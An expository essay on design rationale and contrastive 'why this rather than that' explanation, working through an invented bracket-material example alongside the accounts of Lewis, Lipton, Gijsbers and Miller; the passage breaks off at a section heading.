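# Design rationale and contrastive explanation: why a design is this way rather than another

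## Design decisions, alternatives and reasons

Design rationale is the set of alternatives to a design decision, together with the reasons for and against each. The drawings, models and code that engineers hand over show what they chose, but seldom what else they could have built or why they didn't build it. People who study design rationale ask how to record it, how much effort that takes, who reads the record, and how much anyone can work out later if nobody recorded it. Most of this research comes from engineering and software design. Philosophers have a related literature on "why this rather than that?" questions, which they call contrastive.

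The year 2000 bug is a familiar case of a decision that outlived its reason. As *Rationale* (1998), a draft textbook chapter on software development, tells it, memory was expensive in the sixties and seventies, so programmers stored years as two digits and expected their software to run for only a few years. Memory prices fell, and programmers kept using two digits. A program of that kind computes the age in 2001 of a person born in 1949 as 01 − 49, or −48 years. The original choice was sensible. What got lost was the link between the choice and the price of memory, which might have prompted somebody to reopen it when the price dropped. (A better record would not have cured everything: new systems also had to work with old ones, and that was a fresh reason to stay with two digits.)

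### What a design decision consists of

A design decision is a choice of one option when the designer could have chosen at least one other. Formal definitions include this minimum of two options. For example, *Supporting Design Decisions in Rule-Based Model Transformations* (2026) models the choices open to engineers who write automatic conversions between software models. Each issue *i*, a question such as which naming convention to use, has a set of options δ(*i*) with |δ(*i*)| ≥ 2. Exactly one option in each set is the default, and the fields for pros and cons may be left empty.

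So a design decision can exist without reasons. It can also go unnoticed, because the definition depends on the options the designer could have taken, whether or not the designer considered them. A programmer who uses a familiar program structure out of habit has made a design decision if another structure would also have worked.

*Engineering Decisions in MBSE* (Selmi, Bruel and colleagues, 2026), written with engineers from Airbus, gives a simplified aircraft example. After landing, a cabin can hold some leftover pressure, and opening a door against it may be impossible or may damage the door structure. The aircraft therefore needs a way to release the pressure. One option is to have the doors release it, using a direct mechanical link between the opening mechanism and the pressure relief, which is reliable and keeps the system simpler. The other is to extend the existing control system,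 which makes the controls more complex but saves weight and cost on every door. The aircraft architect chooses the door mechanism.

Reliability, complexity, weight and cost are criteria in this example. A criterion is a standard for comparing options, while a constraint is a condition that an option must meet to be considered. Ashby (2025), in the lecture *Material selection*, applies them in separate steps. Constraints screen out the materials that cannot do the job, and then objectives (his word for criteria) rank the rest. His example is a protective visor for motorcyclists, which must be transparent and mouldable, so an opaque material is rejected however tough it is. Among the materials that pass, the designer may want the toughest or the cheapest, and these objectives can lead to different materials under the same constraints.

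Writers differ in how broadly they define "rationale". *HCI in the software process*, a textbook chapter on designing computer systems for their users, includes any information that explains why a system is the way it is. *Rationale* lists five parts: the issue, the alternatives, the criteria, the argument among the developers, and the decision. In a report on a design rationale workshop, Lee describes a proposal by Gruber, a participant, to define rationale as an explanation that answers a question about why an artifact is designed as it is. Gruber's definition ties rationale to a question, which matters because people can ask "why?" about the same artifact in more than one way.

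### The design space

Most products involve many decisions. *The Role of Design Spaces in Software Design* (Shaw, 2011) defines a design space as the set of decisions about an artifact together with the alternatives for each. Each decision is a dimension, each option is a value on that dimension, and a complete design is a point in the space. If the option sets are O₁ to Oₙ, the space is the product O₁ × … × Oₙ, and a design consists of one option from each set.

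Her example covers ways of sharing information over the web. It has three dimensions, which together give eight points: whether the sender pushes the information or the reader pulls it, whether it is private or public, and whether it has one author or several. Email is push, private and single-author, while a wiki is pull, public and multi-author. Instant messaging falls at the same point as email, though they are different, because the space has only the dimensions someone chose to include.

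The product also overstates the number of real designs, because the dimensions depend on one another. If a program can show or hide a value, the display format matters only when it shows the value. With three formats, multiplication gives six designs, but only four are distinct. Shaw adds that designers often don't know the whole space in advance and fill it in as they go. The design space can therefore include options that no one on the project has thought of.

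### One bracket, two explanations

In an invented example, an engineer needs a bracket that weighs at most 1.5 kg and costs as little as possible. The mass limit is a constraint, and cost is the only criterion. The design space has one dimension, the material, which has three possible values.

| Material | Mass (kg) | Cost (euros) | Within the 1.5 kg limit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steel | 2.9 | 9 | No |
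| Aluminium | 1.2 | 18 | Yes |
| Titanium | 0.9 | 140 | Yes |

Screening removes steel, ranking by cost puts aluminium ahead of titanium, and the engineer chooses aluminium.

In a contrastive question, the fact (the "this") is what is the case, which in the example is the aluminium bracket. The foil (the "that") is something that is not the case, which the questioner compares with the fact.

The engineer chose aluminium rather than steel because the steel bracket is 1.4 kg over the mass limit. Cost can't explain that preference, since steel costs half as much. Cost does explain the choice of aluminium rather than titanium, because the titanium bracket costs 122 euros more. The mass limit can't, since titanium meets it by a wider margin than aluminium. The engineer's single choice therefore has two different explanations, depending on the foil. Philosophers disagree about what makes something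 an answer to a contrastive question in general, but the bracket is simple enough to work with before settling that.

The question "why aluminium?" also has a correct answer, even though it names no alternative. Of the three materials, aluminium is the cheapest that keeps the bracket within 1.5 kg. This explains why it was chosen over the cheaper material, which is too heavy, and over the lighter one, which costs more. The shorter answer "aluminium is light and cheap" doesn't explain the choice, because aluminium is neither the lightest nor the cheapest of the three.

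The two explanations also differ in what would change the choice. Steel would be the choice if the limit rose to 3 kg, but not if its price dropped, even to zero. Titanium would be the choice if its price fell below 18 euros, or if the limit dropped to 1 kg and aluminium no longer met it.

Each mass in the table comes from a further calculation. Ashby does it for about the simplest part, a rod of length *L* that must carry a pulling load *F*. The mass is *m* = *ALρ*, where *A* is the cross-section and *ρ* the density. The rod holds only if *F*/*A* stays below the material's yield strength *σ*. Taking the smallest cross-section at that limit gives *m* = *FLρ*/*σ*, so the load and the material determine the rod's thickness. If the bracket behaved like such a rod, a load more than 25 percent higher would push the aluminium version past 1.5 kg, and titanium would be the only material left. Whether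 aluminium passes the mass limit therefore depends on the load, and a record that leaves the load out is missing part of the reason.

If the project instead had no hard limit and simply preferred a lighter bracket, mass would be a second criterion. In *Objectives in conflict*, Ashby (2025) discusses the common trick of setting an upper limit on one of two objectives so that only the other needs optimising. He accepts this when the limit is real, such as a budget, and otherwise calls it cheating. His method puts a price *α* on each kilogram and picks the option with the lowest *Z* = *C* + *αm*, where *C* is the cost and *m* is the mass. For the bracket, steel is best when *α* is below about 5.3 euros per kilogram, aluminium is best between that and about 407, and titanium is best above 407.

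That is a wide band, but some real projects fall outside it. Ashby gives rough values of 3 to 6 dollars per kilogram for a family car, 100 to 500 for a civil aircraft and 3,000 to 10,000 for a space vehicle. If we treat his dollars as euros, steel and aluminium are nearly tied for the car, aluminium is the best choice over most of the aircraft range, and titanium is the best choice for the spacecraft.

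At 5.50 euros per kilogram the engineer would still choose aluminium, but its advantage would be only 35 cents, so a steel bracket one euro cheaper would reverse the choice. Under the hard limit, the engineer would reject the steel bracket even if it were free. The drawing would be the same in both situations, so nobody could tell from it which one the engineer was in.

### Three states of an alternative

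Some years after the project with the hard limit, a new supplier might offer the titanium bracket for 15 euros. A second engineer, who never met the first, might then open the project file to see whether she can switch. What she can conclude depends on how the first engineer dealt with titanium and how much of that is in the file.

In the best case she finds a line that reads "titanium: rejected, 140 euros against 18 for aluminium". The reason no longer holds, and she knows which number to check. *HCI in the software process* recommends this kind of return to rejected alternatives after the context of a decision has changed. She should still be careful, because the recorded reason was enough to reject the option then but may not be the only thing wrong with it. For example, once the first engineer saw that steel came to 2.9 kg, he had no reason to check whether it would rust in that position.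 If the limit later rises to 3 kg, the recorded objection no longer applies, but someone still has to check for others.

Or she finds only "titanium: rejected". She can't tell from this whether the new price matters, because the objection could have been the cost, a chemical reaction with the part next to it, or a quarrel with a supplier. *What Happens to Rejected Ideas?* (Karlsson and Törlind, 2013) lists grounds for rejection, collected from earlier research, that have nothing to do with whether an idea works, including budget, bad timing and company policy. She can't recover a reason like that by recalculating. She has to find someone who remembers it, or evaluate titanium again from the beginning and hope to find the same problem the first engineer did.

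Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), a software company's proposal for keeping short records of decisions, describes two options for a newcomer who doesn't know why an earlier decision was made. The newcomer can accept the decision blindly, which is harmless until circumstances change, but if a project accumulates too many decisions accepted this way, the team becomes afraid to change anything. The newcomer can also change the decision blindly, which may undo something that supported a requirement nobody has tested yet.

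The reasons may well exist somewhere. In Selmi and colleagues' aircraft example, the weight and performance figures are on the specialist's own computer, the pros and cons are in meeting minutes, and only the result is in the shared aircraft model. An engineer who later asks "why the doors rather than the control system?" can see the fact (the doors) in the model. But the case against the foil (the control system) is scattered over places she may not know about, and the people who could direct her to them may have moved on.

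The remaining possibility is that nobody considered titanium. In that case, she has no hidden objection to uncover, and the new offer may be an improvement that the first engineer missed. She also has no earlier evaluation to build on, so she must do all the checking herself.

This happens with large decisions as well as small ones. Shaw studied videos and transcripts of three pairs of professional software designers, each pair working for one to two hours on a program to simulate traffic lights for engineering students. She found that each pair chose an overall structure almost automatically, without weighing alternatives, and that the three structures were different. When she later mapped the possible designs, she included organising the program as a simulator, a well-known type of system with a standard division into parts. None of the pairs had chosen this option, although they had been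 asked for a simulation program in the first sentence of the task. The sessions were short, and a designer can dismiss an idea without saying so aloud. The transcripts therefore can't prove that nobody considered the option, but they are still far better evidence than most projects leave.

Without transcripts, our second engineer has a harder problem. If the file doesn't mention titanium, she can't tell from it whether nobody considered titanium or somebody rejected it without writing that down. Unrecorded rejections are common. Karlsson and Törlind, summing up earlier work, note that project documents are normally biased towards the ideas that made it into the product, and that the records of some early design sessions consisted only of sketches, from which an outsider could hardly work out why the designers had dropped a concept.

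In *A Rational Design Process*, Parnas and Clements describe their policy of recording every alternative they considered and rejected, along with why they considered it and why they finally rejected it. If the first engineer had followed this policy, she could infer from the missing line that titanium never came up. According to *Design Rationale* (2010), a set of course notes from the University of Cape Town, one benefit of keeping a rationale is that when a better solution appears later, people can see whether the designers discarded it or never considered it. But this inference depends on the designers recording every rejection. If the first engineer left one out because it seemed too obvious to write down, she couldn't distinguish it from an option he had never thought of.

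## What answers the question "why this rather than that?"

Every event has more causes than anyone would mention in explaining it. The philosopher David Lewis gives the example of a car crash in *Causal Explanation*. The icy road, the bald tyre, the drunk driver and the blind corner all helped to cause it, and so did the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's grandmother. If one person says that the cause was the tyre and another says it was the drink, Lewis thinks they disagree only about which part of the crash's causal history matters for their purposes, not about what happened. In his view, explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. This leaves open what information a particular questioner needs.

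The foil often determines which cause answers the question. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton discusses a famine in India, an example from Hart and Honoré's book on causation in the law. A peasant explains the famine by the drought, while a member of the World Health Organization explains it by the government's failure to stock enough food. Both can be right, because they have different foils in mind. The drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of food reserves explains why the famine was in India rather than in other countries.

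Philosophers have proposed several general rules about which causes answer which contrastive questions. Lipton tests three of them, and many of his counterexamples depend on whether the fact and the foil could both have happened. The contrast is compatible if they could, as in "why did Smith rather than Jones fall ill?", and incompatible if they couldn't, as in "why did Johnson rather than Christie win the race?" A questioner can ask about a compatible contrast without assuming that the fact and the foil exclude each other, even though "rather than" suggests that they do. Someone who asks why Jane rather than Frank won the philosophy prize will still want an answer after learning that the committee sometimes awards two.

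### Ruling out the foil

On the exclusion account, one explains the fact on its own and then adds that because it happened, the foil could not have. To explain why Johnson rather than Christie won, one explains why Johnson won and points out that the race could have only one winner.

This can't work for compatible contrasts. Lipton's main example is paresis, a brain disease that untreated syphilis sometimes causes. Suppose Smith has paresis and Jones does not. Smith's illness did nothing to protect Jones, so the second step is false. Yet the question of why Smith rather than Jones has paresis can have a good answer, for example that only Smith had untreated syphilis.

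For incompatible contrasts, the second step is true, but it makes the choice of foil irrelevant. Johnson's win ruled out wins by Christie and Williams equally, so on the exclusion account, whatever explains why Johnson won rather than Christie also explains why he won rather than Williams. Lipton rejects this. If the race took place at high altitude, where Johnson and Williams run especially well but Christie doesn't, the altitude can explain why Johnson beat Christie but not why he beat Williams.

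The aluminium bracket has two explanations, depending on which material is the foil. The exclusion account would give it the same explanation for either foil, so it is inadequate here even though choosing one design option usually does rule out the others.

### A cause that would not have caused the foil

Lewis holds that to explain why the fact occurred rather than the foil, one must cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil occurred. His example is his own trip to Monash University in Australia in 1979, when he might have gone to Oxford instead. Monash's invitation explains why he went there rather than to Oxford, because it helped to cause the trip to Monash and would not have helped to cause a trip to Oxford. His desire to go somewhere he had good friends does not explain the choice, because he had good friends in Oxford too, and the same desire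 would have been a cause of going there.

The account also correctly implies that, in the race, the altitude would have been a cause of a win by Williams but not of a win by Christie.

Lewis's condition is too weak. Suppose that Jones also had syphilis. Smith's syphilis then can't explain why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, but it still meets the condition, because it caused Smith's paresis and would never have caused paresis in Jones. Similarly, India's lack of food reserves would never have caused a famine in Egypt, so by Lewis's condition it explains why the famine was in India rather than in Egypt, even if Egypt had no reserves either. When the fact and the foil concern different people or places, almost any cause of the fact meets the condition.

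Lipton also has a counterexample involving incompatible contrasts, such as a choice between two trips, so limiting Lewis's condition to those contrasts would not fix it. Suppose that Lewis could make only one of the trips, and that both Monash and Oxford invited him. The Monash invitation clearly fails to explain why he went to Monash rather than to Oxford. But it meets Lewis's condition, because it was a cause of his going to Monash and would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford.

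One repair is to compare kinds of cause instead of particular causes. Suppose Lewis goes only to universities that invite him. An invitation would then have been among the causes of a trip to Oxford, so the repaired condition correctly rules out the Monash invitation as an explanation when both universities invited him. But it also wrongly rules out that invitation when only Monash invited him, because if Lewis had gone to Oxford, an invitation would still have been among the causes.

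A design record would have the same fault if it cited the mass limit to explain why the designers chose aluminium over titanium, since both materials meet that limit.

### A difference between the two cases

Lipton's own proposal borrows from John Stuart Mill's method of difference, a nineteenth-century rule for finding causes. The investigator compares a case where an effect occurs with a case where it doesn't. If the first case has one possible cause that the second lacks, and they share all the others, the investigator may infer that this one is a cause of the effect. For example, if syphilis is the only relevant difference between the medical histories of Smith and Jones, it is a cause of paresis.

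Someone who answers a contrastive question already knows at least some of the causes and looks for one that distinguishes the two cases. On the difference account, an explanation of why P rather than Q cites a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q failed to happen. Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones has paresis only if Jones had no syphilis. A drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in a year without drought, but not why India had a famine when another country with a drought did not. If Johnson took steroids, they explain why he beat a runner who took none, but not why he beat one who also took them.

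The two versions of the Monash story show how this differs from Lewis's account and from the repaired form of it.

| Who invited Lewis? | Does the Monash invitation explain why he went there rather than to Oxford? | Lewis's account | Repaired version, with kinds of cause | Difference account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only Monash | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Monash and Oxford | No | Yes | No | No |

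Lewis's account gives "yes" whether or not Oxford wrote to him, and the repaired version gives "no" either way. Only the difference account's answer changes, because it depends on what actually happened in Oxford's case.

The race example takes a little more care here than on Lewis's account, because Johnson and Christie ran at the same altitude. The altitude is therefore not a difference between them, and the explanation has to mention that only Johnson runs well at it. Design requirements are like the altitude. They apply to every option, so the difference lies in how well each option meets them.

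### Questions the difference account leaves open

Lipton calls the account too simple as it stands. One gap is that it requires the absence of a "corresponding" event, but he has no general definition of which events correspond. For example, the fact that Cambridge did not invite Lewis does not help explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. A theory should explain why the missing invitation from Oxford is the relevant one, even though people rarely have trouble seeing that it is.

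How we describe the cause also matters. Suppose we describe the letter from Monash as "an invitation from an Australian university". Oxford sent nothing of that type even in the story where it invited Lewis, so the double invitation would again count as an explanation. The account therefore needs a restriction on how we may describe causes, and Lipton doesn't supply one. He also leaves open whether the corresponding event need only be missing, or must also be one that would have been a cause of the foil, had the foil occurred.

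In real cases, the fact and the foil usually differ in more than one cause. The differences may all favour the same option, as when the rejected one is both heavier and harder to make, or they may conflict, as when it is heavier but cheaper. Lipton doesn't say how many differences an explanation has to cite, or how to treat those that favoured the foil. This gap matters for design rationale because options usually differ on several criteria and a rationale includes the reasons against the chosen option.

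The account also works best with two actual cases to compare, such as two patients or two countries. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but only one thermometer is involved. Similarly, passing through a field may explain why a particle swerved rather than following the straight path it would have taken without the field. In such cases, it is hard to say what the corresponding event would be or where it is missing.

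For such cases Lipton suggests bringing back something like Lewis's "would have". He thinks that someone who asks why Smith rather than Jones has paresis is often interested only in Smith, and wants to know what would have been different earlier if Smith had stayed well. Jones then stands in for the healthy Smith, whom nobody can observe.

Reasoning backwards from a changed effect to its causes usually gives no definite answer. If the match had not lit, perhaps nobody would have struck it, or perhaps someone would have struck it and failed to light it. A specific foil makes the question more definite in two ways, which Lipton calls focussing and fixing. It focusses by narrowing the alternative, since there are fewer ways for Johnson to lose to Christie than for him to lose. It fixes by holding constant whatever the two cases have in common, including similarities the questioner doesn't know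 about. Asking why India, rather than other countries with a drought, had a famine holds the drought constant and leaves the food reserves to vary.

This also deals with the case where both universities invited Lewis. Had he gone to Oxford, Monash would still have invited him.

Lipton argues that Lewis could not easily take this route because of his views on backward reasoning. Lewis held that, on the standard reading of claims about what would have happened, the past would have been the same even if the present had been different. If he had gone to Oxford instead, then, his history would have been exactly the same until the last moment, including the letters and tickets for Monash. Nothing in that history would show that his wish to see friends was a cause of the Oxford trip while the Monash invitation was not.

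A foil is most clearly useful when something has gone wrong. Lipton imagines a car that belches thick black smoke, and an owner who receives a complete derivation of the smoke from the laws of nature and the state of the car. Many of the causes in the derivation also keep the car running, so removing one might only disable the engine. The owner is much more likely to learn what to repair from an explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

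### When the difference is something missing

In Lipton's formulation, the cause is present in the case of the fact and absent in the case of the foil. But people often explain an event by something that did not happen. Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, give the example of a houseplant that died because Daisy did not water it. Here the watering is present only in the case of the foil, where the plant lives. They therefore amend the condition so that the event that makes the difference can occur in either case.

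Their argument is that anyone can swap the fact and the foil. Suppose X dives into the sea to help a swimmer while Y stays on the beach. If X's confidence in the water explains why X rather than Y dived in, then Y's lack of confidence explains why Y rather than X stayed on the beach. It would be odd to accept the first explanation and reject the second.

Lavelle and colleagues argue that the foil limits which absences count as explanations. Without that limit, the death of Daisy's plant might seem to be explained by anyone in the world not watering it, not just Daisy. The normal foil is that the plant goes on living with Daisy looking after it, and in that case no stranger waters it.

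They also describe a test they call difference closure. The investigator changes the history of the fact to match the foil's on the supposed difference, then checks whether the foil occurs. Daisy's housekeeper, for example, might admit that he did not water the plant but point out that it had botrytis, a mould, because Daisy had overwatered it for months. Plants with botrytis die whether or not anyone waters them. Closing the difference by watering the plant would not have saved it, so the lack of water does not explain its death.

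With an incompatible contrast, only one of the two histories happened, and the explainer has to construct the other. It is not always obvious where the constructed history should branch off. In another example from Lavelle and colleagues, Clover leaves the milk out of the fridge and it goes off. She would have put it back as usual if a telephone call about a job interview had not distracted her. The alternative history could branch off at the fridge or at the call. They accept both explanations, although the call may be the better one. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) approaches such comparisons with structural models, which set out formally what depends on what.

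### Does every explanation have a foil?

The question "why this rather than that?" states its foil, the "that". Contrastivists hold that every explanation has a foil, even if nobody states it. Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that every why-question has the same underlying form, which Shan quotes in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*: why P in contrast to the other members of X? X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes P itself.

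In *Explanation and determination*, Gijsbers (2011) discusses van Fraassen's example, "why did Adam eat the apple?" The answer "because he was hungry" may explain why Adam ate the apple rather than throwing it away, but it doesn't explain why he ate the apple rather than one of the other fruits. Since the question is worded the same way in both cases, van Fraassen concludes that the words alone don't settle what needs explaining, and that somebody must also supply the contrast class.

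Alan Garfinkel made a similar point in 1981 with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton replied, "That's where the money is." His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other establishments, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leading an honest life.

In *Contrastive explanations as social accounts*, Khalifa compares demanding an explanation to complaining that a flatmate has left the dishes dirty. Both challenge the other person's right to something, which in the case of an explanation is a claim. Copernicus, for example, held that the Earth moves. His critics objected that the stars should then appear to shift, an effect called parallax, and nobody saw them do so. They wanted to know why the stars were fixed rather than in parallax. Copernicus replied that the stars only appeared fixed, because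 they were much further away than people had assumed.

Khalifa holds that a proper foil is something a person could reasonably have expected in the circumstances, given the theories people take seriously at the time. This excludes nonsensical contrasts, such as why 2 + 2 = 4 rather than London being in Asia. It also fits many questions about designs. When a reviewer asks why a product lacks a familiar safety feature, the reviewer expected to find one, and a good answer has to address that expectation.

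Khalifa also thinks that causal accounts such as Lipton's are too narrow, and he uses an example from Lipton's own writing to show it. If someone throws a bunch of spinning sticks into the air, at any moment during their fall more of them will be near the horizontal than near the vertical, because a stick can be horizontal in many directions but vertical in only two. This explanation is geometrical, not causal. Khalifa can accept it because he asks whether an answer would survive the objections of a community with good arrangements for criticism. His test covers more explanations than the difference account does, but it is harder to apply than checking whether Jones had syphilis.

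### The case against contrastivism

Van Fraassen's and Garfinkel's examples show that some why-questions are ambiguous, but Gijsbers (2017) points out in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* that they can't prove all why-questions are. An opponent can also say that Sutton did explain why he robbed banks, and that the priest just wanted to know more.

Paul Humphreys and Paul Markwick have offered a direct counterexample, in which someone might ask why a sample of copper burned green without wondering why it was green rather than red. A contrastivist can always reply that the foil is the copper not burning green. Khalifa does this, treating "why p?" as a limiting case of "why p rather than not-p?" Gijsbers took the same view in 2011 because it allowed one theory to cover all explanations. By 2017 he thought the move looked ad hoc, and Shan agrees. An explainer can normally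 use the foil to work out which possibilities to set aside, but can't use "not-p" this way.

Michael Strevens argues that the move refutes contrastivism. In Shan's summary, explaining why p rather than not-p requires explaining why not-p failed to occur, while explaining why p does not. The two requests would then be different, so one could not replace the other. The argument is hard to accept in this short form, because not-p failing to occur is the same thing as p occurring.

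Other opponents try to translate contrastive questions into plain ones. According to Temple and Carroll, to explain why P rather than Q is to explain why P and why not Q. Lipton replies that his preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but may not explain why he saw *Jumpers*, because it doesn't explain why he went out at all. Carroll insists that it does. Gijsbers finds that implausible, since a person can hate contemporary plays but hate older ones even more, and that preference can't explain why he is in a theatre.

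Ruben's translation is that P occurred and its occurrence prevented Q. Shan rejects it because of the Smith and Jones case, which also defeats the exclusion account.

Hitchcock offers a better translation, in which explaining why P rather than Q means explaining why P, given that either P or Q happened. The theatre-goer can then assume that he was going to see one of the two plays, so his preference is enough to explain his choice. Shan considers this the most promising of the translations but doubts that it eliminates the contrast. The foil, Q, is now in the background assumptions instead of the question, and a contrastivist can still point to it there.

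### Two uses of "rather than"

Gijsbers argues that part of the dispute comes from treating every "rather than" alike. "Why did Adam eat the apple rather than throw it away?" concerns one case and two outcomes that exclude each other. One explanation covers both why he ate it and why he didn't throw it away. "Why did Smith rather than Jones get paresis?" concerns two cases and combines two questions: why Smith got paresis rather than staying free of it, and why Jones stayed free of it rather than getting it.

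Gijsbers calls the Smith and Jones question a contrast of parallels. The same alternatives are open in each case, the outcomes differ, and the explainer applies the same generalisation to each. If people with untreated syphilis get paresis and nobody else does, the explainer must apply this generalisation once to Smith, who had untreated syphilis, and again to Jones, who did not. The question of why one entrant rather than another won an essay prize also involves two people, but the explainer applies the rule that the best essay wins only once, to the fact that one essay was better.

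(The generalisation about syphilis is a simplification, because very few people with syphilis get paresis. On some theories of explanation Smith's syphilis therefore doesn't explain his paresis at all. The absence of syphilis still explains why Jones escaped.)

If Gijsbers is right, the paresis and famine examples do not count against Lewis's account as a theory of choices between exclusive alternatives. The double invitation still does, because it concerns one traveller who can make only one of two trips. It is therefore the more important counterexample for anyone interested in design decisions.

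Questions about designs can take either form. In the aircraft example, "why do the doors, rather than the control system, release the pressure?" concerns one decision with two options. "Why do the doors release the pressure on this aircraft, when the control system did it on the last one?" concerns two decisions. Answering the second question requires information about both projects, so even a complete rationale for the newer aircraft may not be enough.

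Gijsbers adds that the answer, like the question, needs a contrast. "Because he was hungry" explains why Adam ate the apple rather than leaving it if it means that he was hungry rather than full. To explain why Adam rather than another person ate it, the same answer has to mean that Adam was hungry and the other person was not.

He uses this to solve an old puzzle about irrelevant details. It is wrong to say that some table salt dissolved because a sorcerer had cast a dissolving spell on it, since salt dissolves without one. But suppose the sorcerer's apprentice drops a lump of this salt into water, believing it to be silicon dioxide, and asks why it dissolves. "Because it is hexed salt" is now a good answer. The spell is still irrelevant, but the apprentice will take the contrast to be between salt and silicon dioxide, and that difference does affect whether the lump dissolves.

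In the 2017 article, Gijsbers proposes a way to reconcile contrastivists and their opponents. A full explanation of an event would include everything that made a difference to it, and each contrastive explanation is a fragment of that. Nobody can give the full version, so every explanation people actually give is partial. He thinks the two sides are left disagreeing only about whether the full version or the fragments should be called "explanation".

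Shan replies that on these terms the distinction may no longer be worth keeping, because one of its two categories has no actual examples. He also thinks both sides' arguments are incomplete. Contrastivists try to translate plain explanations into contrastive ones and their opponents do the reverse, but each side would have to show that the translation works only in its own direction. If it works in both, the choice between them is a matter of convention.

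## Contrasts with a design that was never built

The engineer who chose the aluminium bracket never made a steel one. A rejected design usually exists only as a sketch or a few figures in a calculation. Lipton's difference account is harder to apply here because it works best with two actual cases. Someone who asks why Smith rather than Jones has paresis can examine both men, but there is only one bracket to examine.

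The missing second case matters less than it may seem, because comparing two actual cases doesn't explain anything by itself. A philosophy blog post, *Different Senses of “Contrastive Explanation”*, illustrates this with two friends, only one of whom bought a house. The buyer has a well-paid job and black shoes, while the other is a poor philosopher with red shoes. The job helps explain the purchase because the buyer would not have bought the house on a philosopher's income. The shoes don't help explain it, because she would have bought the house in red shoes too. Comparing the friends suggests possible explanations, but choosing between them requires a claim about what the buyer would have done in other circumstances.

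With a design, an engineer can go straight to that kind of claim. The problem is where to get it from.

### Structural models

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations that determine their values. For the bracket, the variables could be the mass limit, the mass and price of each material, and the chosen material. The equation for the chosen material selects the cheapest one whose mass is within the limit. The other values come from outside the model, for example from the customer and the suppliers.

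Variables that have an equation are endogenous, and those that nothing in the model determines are exogenous. The mass limit can be endogenous even though the customer sets it, because its equation copies an exogenous variable, the customer's requirement. A context gives a value to every exogenous variable, and the equations then determine the values of the rest.

To make an intervention, we replace one variable's equation with a fixed value, leave the other equations unchanged and recalculate. If we set the mass limit to 3 kg, for example, the choice becomes steel. Nobody has to build a steel bracket to find this out, but the answer depends on the equations being right. If the engineer disliked steel and would have avoided it under any limit, the model's prediction is wrong.

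We can also intervene on the choice itself. If we set it to steel, the limit stays at 1.5 kg and the bracket is 1.4 kg too heavy. We can answer "why not steel?" either with this result or with the intervention on the limit, which shows what would have led the engineer to choose steel.

In *Contrastive Explanation*, Tim Miller defines contrastive causes by asking what would have led to the foil. He starts from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of cause. Roughly, *X* = *x*, where *X* is one or more variables, is an actual cause of an outcome if both are true, changing *X* would have changed the outcome (perhaps with some other variables held at their actual values), and no smaller set of variables would have been enough.

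A contrastive cause is a pair, ⟨*X* = *x*, *X* = *y*⟩, that satisfies five conditions:

- *X* = *x* is at least part of an actual cause of the fact.
- The foil is false.
- There is some hypothetical setting of the model in which *X* = *y* is at least part of a cause of the foil.
- Every variable in *X* has a different value in *x* and *y*.
- No larger set of variables satisfies the other conditions.

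Miller's example is a program that identifies insects and spiders in pictures. In its simplified biology, bees and flies both have six legs and five eyes, but a bee has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and two wings. If someone asks why the program labelled a picture "bee" rather than "fly", the contrastive causes are the stinger and the number of wings. The six legs are also a cause of the label "bee", since the program would not have used it for an animal with five legs, but they aren't a contrastive cause because a fly has six too.

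In the bracket model, ⟨limit = 1.5, limit = 3⟩ is a contrastive cause of the choice of aluminium rather than steel. The price of steel is not a contrastive cause, because no change in it would have changed the choice.

For titanium, ⟨price = 140, price = 17⟩ qualifies, as expected. ⟨limit = 1.5, limit = 1⟩ also qualifies, because at 1 kg the aluminium bracket is too heavy and only titanium is left. The second pair is surprising because both materials meet the actual limit. But an engineer might well answer "why not titanium?" with "we didn't need anything that light", and Miller's definition allows that answer.

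The model therefore gives more than one answer, and Miller makes the choice between them depend on what the questioner knows. A contrastive explanation has to include something the questioner was unsure about, and no more than is needed. A colleague who knows the mass limit but not the price of titanium needs to be told the price, while a buyer who knows the prices but has never seen the specification needs to be told the limit. If the questioner doesn't know the selection rule, perhaps because she thinks the firm always uses the lightest material, the explanation also has to include the relevant part of the equation.

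If no setting of the variables would produce the foil, the third condition fails and there is no contrastive cause. Miller thinks this is reasonable, because the right reply is that the foil is impossible, not that it differs from the fact. Whether a foil is impossible depends on what the modeller allows to vary. Steel is possible in the model above because the limit is a variable. If the modeller instead fixed the limit at 1.5 kg and the mass of the steel bracket at 2.9 kg, no setting of the other variables could make steel the choice.

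### When there is a second case

Miller calls a question "counterfactual" if its foil is imagined and "bi-factual" if it has the form "why P but Q?" and concerns two things that happened. Gijsbers similarly distinguishes one case with two possible outcomes from two cases with different outcomes. Miller adds formal definitions of the answers.

Suppose the previous version of the product had a mass limit of 3.2 kg, and someone asks why its bracket was steel but the new one is aluminium. Both contexts are real, so we can run them through the same equation and get ⟨limit = 1.5, limit = 3.2⟩ without imagining either one. If the firm previously used whatever material the workshop had in stock, the equation has also changed, and Miller's general definition allows the explanation to cite that change. The definition also covers questions about why two outcomes are the same, such as why the bracket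 is still aluminium after the customer lowered the limit from 2 kg to 1.5 kg.

People do want such comparisons. Miller cites a study in which some clinicians using diagnostic software in intensive care wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms, whether or not the diagnosis was the same. When he published the article in 2021, he knew of no work in explainable AI that addressed this kind of question.

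Taken literally, the bi-factual definition is too broad. Suppose aluminium cost 16 euros when the steel bracket was designed and costs 18 now. Today's price is a cause of the choice of aluminium, because at more than 140 euros the engineer would have used titanium. The old price was a cause of the choice of steel, because at less than 9 euros aluminium would have been chosen instead. The two prices differ, so they satisfy the definition. But bringing back the old price would not bring back the steel bracket, so the test that rules out the colour of the shoes also rules out the price difference.

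### Solving again with the foil forced

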